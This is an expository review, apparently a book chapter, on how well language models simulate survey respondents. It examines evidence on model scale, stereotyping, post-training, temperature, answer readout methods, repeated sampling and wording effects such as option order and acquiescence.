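Proper training makes interviewers better at their job. Daikeler (2019), in *The Application of Evidence-Based Methods in Survey Methodology*, combined 66 experimental comparisons from 19 publications, in which the comparison groups had received an hour's introduction at most. Training raised response rates and reduced the number of unanswered questions. Trained interviewers were also more accurate at reading out questions, following up answers and recording them. The gains ranged from 5 to 40 percentage points. Programmes that combined several methods, such as practice with feedback and monitoring, worked better.

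Interviewers speed up as they complete more interviews. *Adjusting to the Survey*, by Pirralha, Haag and von Maurice, found this again in a German telephone survey on education. Shorter interviews may be more fluent or more careless. West and Blom's review links experience to higher response rates, but the evidence on whether experienced interviewers collect better answers is mixed.

The training experiments mostly measured how interviewers behaved, and good behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. In the laboratory studies of standardised interviewing, interviewers who followed every rule still recorded the same wrong answers. A language model could likewise become better at playing a persona without making the survey more accurate. Developers make models more capable mainly by training larger base models on more text and by post-training them more heavily, and these two methods affect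 survey answers differently.

### Larger base models

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of size alone by comparing 85 base models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). All had the same design and were trained on the same collection of web text, but the computation used to train them varied a hundredfold. The last column of the table shows the share of the variation in the models' error that training computation explained.

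| Task | Source of the human data | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Predict how a narrowly defined group splits over the answers to a question | World Values Survey | 85% |
| Predict a participant's next choice in a psychology experiment | Psych-101, a collection of experiments | 97% |
| Predict a person's answer in 2019 from the same person's answers since 1986 | Americans' Changing Lives, a long-running survey | 88% |

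In all three tasks, error fell steadily as computation increased. These percentages measure how regular the improvement was, but not how large it was or how much error remained.

For opinions, the researchers measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the options, where *p* is the share of people who choose an option and *q* is the probability the model gives it. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The researchers also tested 35 publicly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the lowest error was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar. On a yes/no question that splits people evenly, an error of 0.23 would mean predicting about 80% for one side, and an error of 0.48 would mean predicting about 89%.

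Models that did better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning also tended to predict opinions better, but this relationship was much stronger for some countries than others. General ability explained 60% of the variation in error for Canada, 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was stronger for countries whose big cities appeared more often in the web text. A larger model can learn more from the text it is trained on, but it can't make up for text that nobody wrote or that the developer didn't collect.

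Ziems and colleagues estimate that the error for Myanmar could approach zero with as little as 83 times the computation. This seems too optimistic, because their calculation subtracts 0.25 from the error for every tenfold increase in computation. With slightly more computation, the error would be negative, which is impossible. The scaling law they describe is a power law, in which each tenfold increase multiplies the error by the same factor. If the slope of −0.25 belongs to that law, 83 times the computation would reduce the error from 0.48 to only about 0.16. Even a perfect model would not score zero, because some of the human groups contain only about 30 people, so few that chance alone produces an error of about 0.05 on a four-option question.

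They are much less hopeful about predicting individual lives. The best model predicted 65% of people's 2019 answers correctly. Gaining another 5 percentage points would require more than 1,000 times the computation, and the estimated maximum accuracy is 77%.

Size also made little difference in at least a third of the psychology experiments. In many of these experiments, people choose repeatedly between options that give different numbers of points. Larger models predicted the choices better when the options' payoffs were independent. In an experiment where the payoffs were correlated, so that people could learn about one option from another, larger models were no better. Larger models also did not reliably match people's risk aversion more closely.

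To test whether the models lacked relevant training data, Ziems and colleagues trained models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters directly on data from the experiments. Of the five experiments where size had helped least, four still showed no significant advantage for the largest models over the smallest. The largest models did have an advantage in the fifth, which concerned how people value later rewards. The problem in that experiment was probably a lack of suitable training data, which researchers can fix, but improving results in the other four may require something other than larger models.

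### Accuracy and stereotypes

Larger size seems to help less in studies where post-trained models play individual people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested two Llama models and two Claude models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS) and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covered 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. They built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half.

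They also calculated a stereotyping index, which is the share of the variation in answers that a characteristic such as education explains among the synthetic respondents, minus the share it explains among real people. An index above 0 means the model exaggerates the importance of the characteristic. The table gives the results when each model had to choose a single answer.

| Source of the answers | Correct, GSS | Correct, WVS | Median index, GSS | Median index, WVS |
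|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% | 0.051 | 0.136 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% | 0.048 | 0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% | 0.081 | 0.107 |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% | – | – |

The larger Llama model guessed people's answers better than the smaller one on both surveys. Sonnet, the more capable Claude model, beat Haiku only on the WVS. None of the four beat the lookup table, and a simple regression beat the table on the GSS, with 62.2% correct. The WVS scores understate how close the models came, because many of the survey's questions use a ten-point scale and a near miss counts as wrong. The best model missed by 1.83 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the lookup table.

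Both of the more capable models stereotyped more than their smaller counterparts on both surveys. In the most extreme example, confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' answers but up to 67% in a model's. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically two to four times as large in the models' answers as in real people's. Sonnet's answers gave the wrong group as the one with the strongest opinion in half of the GSS comparisons and 72% of the WVS ones.

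However, chance probably accounts for part of the stereotyping. Each model answered each question as only about 100 people. If 100 people fall into seven political groups, politics will explain about 6% of the variation in their answers on average, even when it makes no difference. The human figures come from the full surveys, where chance adds almost nothing, so the comparison is biased against the models. Chance could explain much of the median index on the GSS, but not a figure of 67%. It also can't easily explain why the more capable models had higher values, since all four played the same people.

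A draft paper with a much larger sample found a similar pattern. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions in the role of more than 17,000 participants in a 2021 US survey. They used the answers to place real and synthetic respondents on a single political scale, then compared the distance between Democrats and Republicans among the real respondents with the distance among the synthetic ones. The last column shows the median amount by which the models exaggerated that distance.

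| Models | Approximate size (billions of parameters) | Correct answers | Exaggeration of the distance between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 2 to 4 | 67.2% | 160% |
| Small | 8 to 9 | 66.5% | 120% |
| Medium | 12 to 14 | 69.5% | 189% |
| Large | 20 to 32 | 70.1% | 264% |
| Commercial | Mostly undisclosed | 70.7% | 262% |

The commercial models were about 4 points more accurate than the small ones, but their exaggeration was more than twice as large. Most of the commercial models were cheap or older, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

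Shor and colleagues found that the models' answers depended heavily on party and reflected other characteristics much less accurately. Their figures for GPT-3.5 don't support their further conclusion that models do worse for rare groups, such as Black Republicans. Its estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 26.9 points for Black Republicans and 29.0 points for white Republicans, a much larger group. The error for the whole population was only 10.3 points because errors for different parties partly cancelled out.

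A model can get better at guessing individuals' answers while stereotyping groups more and representing the population less well. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy. A model that answers yes for every Democrat and no for every Republican will be right about 70% of individuals. A model that answers yes for a random 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans will reproduce public opinion exactly but be right about only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If the parties are of equal size, party explains 16% of the variation in real people's answers but all of the variation in the first model's answers.

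The difference in measures helps to reconcile these findings with the improvement among base models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalizes stereotypes, because it becomes infinite if a model gives no probability to an option that some people choose. A base model can reduce this error only by bringing its probabilities closer to the distribution of people's answers. A count of correct guesses about individuals is instead highest when the model always picks each person's most likely answer.

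The studies also used different kinds of models. Ziems and colleagues worked from base models, and the 85 in their main comparison differed only in scale. The other two studies used post-trained models that differed in more than size. Even the two Llama models came from different releases. Some of the extra stereotyping in larger models may therefore come from their post-training.

### What post-training does to the spread of answers

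In post-training, developers reward the responses that people or automated graders rate most highly, which concentrates the model's probabilities on those responses. This suits an assistant, which should give its best answer every time, but a survey also needs the less common answers in the right proportions.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) found that models' opinions match those of some groups of Americans better than others, and that base models came closer to the distribution of human answers.

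Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew survey. Each model did two tasks. In emulation, it answered each question 100 times in its own words as a member of the public, and another model matched the answers to the survey's four options. In estimation, it stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The researchers repeated both tasks for six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes.

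The table shows the average percentage of a model's answers that would have to move to another option to match the human distribution.

| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

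Base models were clearly better at emulation. Post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs and nearly equal in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on estimation, did best, with 14.2%.

Although the base models had an advantage at emulation, their error was about the same as the 27.1% that giving each of the four options 25% would produce. They did better on a measure that also counts how far each answer has to move along the scale, beating equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons. Their wrong answers were therefore usually close to the right ones.

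Post-trained models did worse at emulation than an equal-shares baseline because they repeated themselves. Their answers to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with one another as the base models' answers did, even though the researchers set a high temperature to encourage variety.

Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. One simple possible explanation for the shrinkage is that 30% of a base model's answers don't depend on the persona, which would reduce every difference to exactly 70%. Base models were also better than post-trained models at reproducing which groups were close to each other and which were far apart.

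Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is in turn playing a Democrat or a Republican, and that answers lose variety because the same assistant character plays every respondent. They acknowledge that post-training may simply make output less random. This simpler explanation explains much of the pattern, because a model that nearly always gives each group's most common answer will also exaggerate the differences between groups.

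### Skill or survey mode?

In both Olmo versions, the larger model was better at stating how the public would answer. But the larger base model was no better at emulating respondents, and the larger post-trained model was worse. A researcher who wants only population percentages therefore has good reason to choose a more capable model and ask it for them directly, but one who wants individual synthetic respondents has much less reason to expect such a model to help.

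Post-training is more like a change of survey mode than like interviewer training, which should make results from different interviewers easier to compare because it reduces departures from a common procedure. Post-training shifts results in a consistent direction, making it harder to compare a base model with its post-trained version. If a researcher ran a survey with a base model one year and its post-trained version the next, the differences between groups would roughly triple even if nobody had changed their mind.

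A researcher with access to both versions could measure that change and allow for it, as survey researchers do when they move from telephone to web. Researchers can't do this for the most advanced commercial models, because developers don't release the base versions. A new commercial release may also differ from the previous one in size and post-training. Hou and Wang's advice to revalidate results after every change of model therefore applies even when the new model is more capable.

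## What do temperature and the method of reading off an answer change?

Even with the model, persona and question fixed, a researcher still has to choose a readout, the rule that turns the model's output into one survey answer. She may also be able to change the model's probabilities with the temperature setting. Either choice can change the average answer as well as the spread of answers.

### How temperature moves an average

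A temperature of *T* raises each option's probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability = *p*^(1/*T*) / sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all options

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three options scored 1, 2 and 3. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, so the formula squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

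| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.72 | 0.77 |

A low temperature moves the average towards the most probable option, and a high one moves it towards the middle of the scale. The average stays the same only in special cases, such as symmetrical probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A researcher who raises the temperature because her synthetic respondents give answers that are too similar will therefore usually change the survey's main result.

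In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) correct the shift in the average by multiplying each new probability by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the option's score. They choose *β* so that the average returns to its value at *T* = 1. In the example at *T* = 2, the corrected probabilities are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The average is 1.50 again, but the standard deviation is only 0.68, so the correction removes nearly all the extra spread. Raising the temperature with this correction can add more spread when a model puts almost all its probability on one option in the middle of a scale. Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using human answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to the human ones.

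### Why experiments on temperature disagree

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, temperatures from 0 to 1.5 had no detectable effect on the models' similarity to real employees. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer questions about artificial intelligence as participants in a Eurobarometer survey, and the distributions of answers also stayed stable when the temperature changed. But Abels and colleagues, who compared models with World Values Survey results from ten countries, found that lowering the temperature increased the error with every kind of prompt they tried. A temperature of 0.3, which an earlier study had used, did worse than the default of 1.

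The studies measured different things. Abels and colleagues measured the error in each country's average answer, which temperature changes. They also calculated the averages directly from the models' probabilities, so randomness in sampled answers could not hide a small shift.

The similarity score in *Plausible but Not Valid* gives only a quarter of its weight to how often a model uses each option. Much of the rest depends on correlations between answers, which do not change if everyone's answer rises by the same amount. The score is also imprecise. Its standard error was typically between 0.02 and 0.04 in *Probable but Not Valid*, a later study of the same 100 employees, so a small effect of temperature would be hard to detect.

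D'Ecclesiis and colleagues combined several questions into each outcome, so shifts on different questions can cancel out. If a higher temperature moves the average answer to one question from 1.5 to 1.7 and the average answer to another from 2.5 to 2.3, both have moved towards the middle of the scale, but their combined average is still 2.0.

Temperature also has little effect when a model is nearly certain. If one option has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, a temperature of 1.5 raises the second to only about 0.045. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found far more extreme probabilities. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. They estimate that producing the requested split would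 require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allowed a maximum of 2.

On 20 survey questions, Jang and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.5 reduced the error by only 1.5 percentage points. Varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona from call to call reduced it by 11 points. In each call the model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, but that answer sometimes changed between calls.

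Researchers cannot always choose the temperature. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested 0.7, but OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, and others whose services reject the setting, ran at the developer's default. Differences between such models may therefore partly reflect different temperatures. If a developer changes the default in a new release, users cannot separate the effect of the new default from the effect of the new model.

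### Four ways to read off an answer

The choice of readout can matter more than the temperature. With the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for options 1, 2 and 3, a researcher could record the most probable option (1), round the average of 1.5 up to the nearest option (2), or draw an option at random. If 1,000 personas all had these probabilities, the same model output would give a survey average of 1.00, 2.00 or about 1.50, respectively.

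Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight readouts using 32 million simulated answers from ten post-trained or reasoning models. The main types were:

- **First-token probabilities.** The researcher looks up the probability of the first token of each option, such as the start of "Trump" or "Clinton".
- **Free text, then coding.** The model answers in its own words, and a second step assigns the text to an option.
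- **Forced choice.** The software allows the model to output only one of the listed options.
- **Stated distribution.** The model writes down a probability for every option.

The table compares them on reported votes in three elections. The error is the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option to match the human results within subgroups, such as women or people from one state. The errors are estimates for one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, calculated from the researchers' regressions. The last column shows how well larger models' answers agreed when the researchers reversed the order of the options or labelled them with letters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

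| Readout | Error, US 2016 | Error, Germany 2017 | Error, Germany 2025 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 32% | 48% | 58% | 0.27 |
| Free text, then coding | 39% | 30% | 27% | 0.76 |
| Forced choice | 37% | 31% | 29% | 0.74 |
| Stated distribution | 29% | 26% | 28% | 0.60 |

First-token probabilities did badly on the German elections, which had nine or ten options, and were the least consistent method. One likely reason is that a post-trained model may begin its reply with words such as "My answer is", so the first token reveals little about the answer. This does not undermine the early results from GPT-3, because it was a base model completing a sentence in which a candidate's name was the natural next word.

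Across all the surveys, stated distributions reproduced subgroups best. Forced choice was generally better for predicting individual votes. As the previous section explained, these two goals conflict. Having models reason before answering took far more computing time and did not consistently help.

### Who codes the free text?

Free text lets the model answer without a set format, but the answer must then be converted into a number, and researchers often use the same model to write the answer and rate it. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, compares this to students grading their own exams. In the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote survey answers, which were rated on a five-point scale in three ways. Haiku rated its own answers, GPT-4o rated the same answers, and a program compared them with five sample statements, one for each point on the scale.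 The program used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find which statements each answer most resembled.

The errors in Haiku's ratings had a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.87 for the embedding method. Vera Pichardo interprets this as a tendency of language models to compress variation. GPT-4o's ratings had almost the same error variance as Haiku's, so using a second language model does not help, and self-grading does not seem to be the cause. The small variance may reflect greater accuracy rather than a fault. Haiku gave exactly the expected rating 87% of the time and GPT-4o 83%, against 65–67% for the embedding method.

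A method that rates single texts accurately may still produce an unrealistic distribution, though. The PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive study of consumer products also used embeddings, and according to Vera Pichardo, its distributions resembled human ones more closely than those it got by having the model rate its own text. Using free text gives the researcher more choices to make, because the embedding method has its own temperature, which controls how strongly the closest statement dominates the rating. Vera Pichardo first set it to 0.2 and then found that 0.15 worked better.

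### Describing opinion instead of acting it out

A researcher can also skip the personas and ask the model for the distribution of the population's answers. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from Pew surveys. Answers from 100 personas had an average error of 46%, while a single request for the distribution had an error of 22%. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not help, as the error was 48%.

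The personas did badly partly because their answers hardly varied. When the researchers repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, 57 produced the same answer every time. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's description was worst, its error was still only 34%, compared with 49% for the personas, which suggests that the advantage of asking directly isn't limited to questions the model knows well.

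Like Grief-Albert and colleagues, Jang and colleagues link the lack of variation to post-training. They asked successive versions of one model, OLMo 2, to produce answers in set proportions. The average error was 24% for the base model and rose to 32%, 41% and 44% over three stages of post-training. Another model, Qwen2.5, showed no such increase after extra training on code and other text without instructions to follow.

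The "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B matched a 70/30 split to within 2 points, although it failed on the other four distributions in the same test. A description contains no individual respondents, so a researcher who asks about one question at a time cannot see whether people who support one policy also support another. The error figures don't measure this drawback.

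### One set of probabilities, three sets of answers

Decision models, which became widely available in September and October 2026, seem to offer both individuals and distributions. A decision model reads a persona and returns a probability for every point on every scale, without writing any text. *Probable but Not Valid* tested 14 of them using the same data from Lithuanian employees and the same similarity score as the earlier study. The table shows the results for Jev 1.13, the best model under the standard readout, when the researchers turned the same probabilities into answers in three ways. All scores run from 0 to 1.

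| Recorded answer | Overall score | Distribution | Correlations | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, rounded | 0.681 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Most probable option | 0.786 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Random draw | 0.700 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

Among 47 ordinary language models, Jev would rank 27th if its answers were read off by rounding and fifth if they were read off by taking the most probable option. Most of that difference comes from the indirect effect, the least reliable part of the score, but a company could still advertise the fifth place. The analyst therefore has to choose the method of reading off answers before seeing the results.

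For all 14 models, random draws made the distribution more realistic but the correlations less realistic. The correlations became less realistic because the program draws each answer separately. Real employees who are more enthusiastic than their age and job would suggest tend to be enthusiastic on many questions, but a high draw on one question doesn't make a synthetic employee more likely to draw a high answer on the next. An ordinary language model that writes all 68 answers in one text can keep them consistent, because each answer can depend on the earlier ones.

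GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI offers in both forms, scored 0.57 on correlations when it wrote its answers and 0.34 as a decision model with rounding. The method of reading off the answer may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts and the service also differed and the two forms may not be exactly the same model.

### Repeated draws are not new respondents

Researchers may try to compensate for random variation by asking each persona the same question many times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much such repetition helps in a labelling task. Seven models judged whether solutions to reasoning problems agreed with a reference answer. Each model rated every item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under three versions of the prompt.

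Ratings of the same item were correlated, as answers collected by the same interviewer are, but far more strongly. On the main set of 150 items, the correlation ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, even after the researchers separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Dividing ten ratings by the design effect, 1 + 9ρ, gives the equivalent of between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the most varied ratings, going from 10 to 20 ratings would raise this effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89, and it could not exceed 1.99 however many ratings were collected. Across all the tests, an analyst who treated the ten ratings as independent would typically report a standard error that was too small by a factor of 2.7.

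Asking different models works somewhat better than asking one model repeatedly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how sentences relate in meaning, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Because their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

Unlike a labelling task, which has a correct answer for every item, a survey does not have one for every persona, but repetition has the same limit in both. A thousand draws can show that a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for a certain persona, but not that 80% of the people who fit the description would say yes.

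In *Probable but Not Valid*, repeated questioning measured language models' predictions for each person precisely, but those predictions were much too confident. Each of 31 models answered a questionnaire up to 20 times as each of 30 real employees. A typical model's repeated answers varied about as much as a random choice between 1.4 equally likely options, compared with 3.9 for the real employees' answers. For all 31 models, the combined answers for all the personas predicted an employee's real answers better than the repeated answers for that employee's own persona did.

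### Wavering respondents and careless interviewers

People with mixed feelings also change their answers between interviews, as Zaller and Feldman's account predicts. Drawing a model's answers at random from its probabilities can look like the same process. If it is, the right temperature is the one at which synthetic respondents change their answers as often as people do.

The temperature setting affects both how much synthetic respondents differ from one another and how much each one's answers vary when the survey is repeated. Suppose 100 people fit the same persona, and 60 of them always say yes while the other 40 always say no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 will reproduce the group's 60/40 split. But if the researcher repeats the survey, about 48% of the synthetic respondents will change their answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), although none of the real people would. Lowering the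 temperature makes the synthetic respondents more consistent, but then nearly all of them say yes. No temperature reproduces both the split and the consistency unless the persona includes whatever separates the 60 from the 40.

A careless interviewer is a better match for high temperatures. If she sometimes ticks a box at random, the answers spread out and the average moves towards the middle of the scale, as in the example at *T* = 2. Low temperatures have no such counterpart, because even the most careful interviewer records people's disagreements, whereas lowering the temperature reduces disagreement until everyone with the same persona gives the same answer. Carelessness also varies from one interviewer to another, while a temperature setting applies the same rule to every answer in the survey.

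In that respect temperature is more like an instrument effect, such as a change in the answer scale, but measuring its effect doesn't require a split-ballot experiment. A researcher can use the model's probabilities for each answer to calculate the result at every temperature without running the survey again, unless the developer hides those probabilities.

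## Do language models react to question wording as people do?

Researchers can run a split-ballot experiment on a language model by changing the question and asking again. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, did this with nine models, all versions of Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. They changed opinion questions from Pew surveys in ways that earlier research had found to shift people's answers. Each model answered the original and changed versions 50 times each, without a persona. The table shows how many models shifted significantly, on average across the questions, in the same direction as people.

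| Change to the question | Usual effect on people | Same direction | Opposite direction | No clear shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest an answer and ask for agreement | More people choose it | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ask about forbidding instead of allowing | Fewer people want a ban | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reverse a written list of options | Options gain when they move to the top | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Add "don't know" | Fewer people choose the middle option | 5 | 1 | 3 |
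| Remove the middle option | People move to the mild options beside it | 6 | 1 | 2 |

No model matched people on all five changes. Llama 2 70B came closest, matching them on four, as did Solar, a version of it trained further to follow instructions.

Two rows are hard to interpret. In the "forbid" row, the researchers subtracted the share of A answers to one version from the share of B answers to the other, so a model that always answers A would score −100 points. A tendency to answer A could therefore explain why the three base versions of Llama 2 scored between −42 and −60. In the row for reversed lists, the researchers treat a positive score as a preference for the top, but the published formula gives a positive score when models choose an option more often when it is at the bottom, so the directions in that row are uncertain.

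The researchers also tested typing errors, such as scrambled letters inside words, which people can usually read past. These errors significantly changed every model's answers. When a question invited agreement, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that matched the suggestion rose by 5.5 percentage points, but scrambling the letters lowered the share choosing the same option by 28.7 points. Because the typing errors had about five times as large an effect, the 5.5-point shift is weak evidence that the model reacts to wording as people do.

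The chat versions of Llama 2 generally reacted less than the base versions to changes that affect people's answers, and more to typing errors. In 21 of the 27 comparisons where typing errors affected both versions, the chat version's answers changed more.

A model can also match people's opinions without matching their reactions to changes in the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct came almost equally close to the distribution of Americans' answers, but they reacted very differently to these changes. Checking a model's percentages against a real survey therefore doesn't show how it will respond to a new wording.

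### The option labelled "A"

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured the preference for the letter A in 43 models. They recorded the probability of each answer letter on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. Americans split almost evenly on some of these questions, such as their sex, while nearly all give the same answer to others, such as whether they gave birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread out on both kinds of question.

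The researchers then varied the order of the options but kept the letters in alphabetical order, so each answer was sometimes labeled A. On a two-option question, an unbiased model would choose A half the time. All the models were substantially biased, and those with at most a few billion parameters tended to give the same letter almost every time.

Averaging over all the orders of the answer options removed nearly all the differences between base models, which gave each option about the same probability regardless of model size or question. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

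This result changes the meaning of some earlier findings about whose opinions models reflect. Suppose one group splits 50/50 on a question and another splits 90/10. A model that gives both options the same probability will seem to represent the first group, although it has learned nothing about either. The 2023 study *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found that base models best matched people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that these groups' answers were the most evenly split across the options.

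They did not use personas, and they took the models' answers from first-token probabilities, which often work badly for post-trained models. The results for base models are therefore more reliable.

In a further experiment, the researchers shuffled the letters and the positions separately, so that A could also label the last option. The letter affected the models' answers more than the position did, especially in small models. The researchers suspected this was because many English sentences begin with the word "A". Even more begin with "I", so they replaced the label B with I, and the small models switched their preference to I. When they used letters that are similarly common in English, such as R, S and N, the models' preference for particular letters shrank somewhat, but their preference for particular positions grew.

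### The last option on the list

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave nine post-trained models 62 questions from the World Values Survey and altered the questions in ten ways, producing more than 167,000 simulated interviews. All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%.

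These are relative increases, so they can't be compared directly with the average gain of 2.19 percentage points in Gallup's telephone experiments. An increase of 2,027% would take an option that a model chose 2% of the time to about 43%, while an option chose half the time could at most double. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that a later version of the study covered 18 models and found the same preference in almost all of them.

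Giving a model a persona does not remove the effect. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scales for a small model, Phi-3-mini, that was playing members of different groups. The average answer differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A version trained further on particular groups' opinions had a similar problem. The effect may be this large partly because the model is small.

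People tend to favour the top of a list that they read and the end of a list that they hear. A language model has the whole list in its input when it answers, much like someone reading a questionnaire, yet these models shifted towards the end of the list, as telephone respondents do. The preference for A is the opposite effect, because A normally labels the first option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that preference about equally strong in base and post-trained models, which makes post-training a less likely explanation for the difference, although Rupprecht and colleagues tested no base models. The two studies also used different questions and different methods of extracting answers, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

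The table shows how the nine models reacted to some of the other changes.

| Change to the question | Result in the nine models |
|---|---|
| Remove "don't know" | Weak shift to the middle in some small models, hardly any in most larger ones |
| Add a middle option | Larger models moved towards the centre on scales of every length; smaller ones were inconsistent |
| Paraphrase the question | Larger change in most models than from replacing single words with synonyms |
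| Add typing errors | Larger change from wrong letters than from swapped ones |
| Paraphrase and reverse the options | Largest change of all in eight of the nine models |

Rupprecht and colleagues recommend larger models because their answers are generally more stable. That is sensible for a researcher who wants consistent results, but a model that never reacts to wording can't predict how people will react to it. The paraphrasing results don't show whether the models reacted too much, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some, and no people answered both versions.

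### Do models tend to agree?

Six of the nine models in the first experiment moved towards agreement, but the rewritten questions began with phrases such as "Wouldn't you agree". Braun (2025) argues in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that "yes" and "no" are ambiguous replies to such questions. Braun tested five models on about 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. One version might ask whether a clause is valid or void, another whether the model agrees that the clause is valid, and a third whether the model disagrees.

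Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, but the published counts support a different conclusion. A consistent model should say yes to either agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so the two percentages of yes answers should add up to 100%. Any excess is the minimum share of cases in which the model said yes to both, as in Schuman and Presser's experiment on the causes of crime.

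| Model | Agreed with the statement | Disagreed with the statement | Said yes to both (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 0% |

By this test, four of the five models show acquiescence in English, meaning that they tend to say yes. The excess among people was about 16% in the crime experiment. In Polish, all five models said yes to both in at least some cases, and in German two did. Braun reached his conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with choices of "void" in the neutral version, but "no, I don't disagree" means that the clause is valid.

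The counts also contain evidence against acquiescence. When Braun replaced a choice between two options with a yes/no question, all five models chose the first option less often in English, whereas acquiescence would have made them choose it more often. GPT-4o chose it 63% of the time in the neutral version but said yes only 37% of the time. The double negative in the "disagree" question may also have confused the models, and classifying a contract clause is a different task from giving an opinion.

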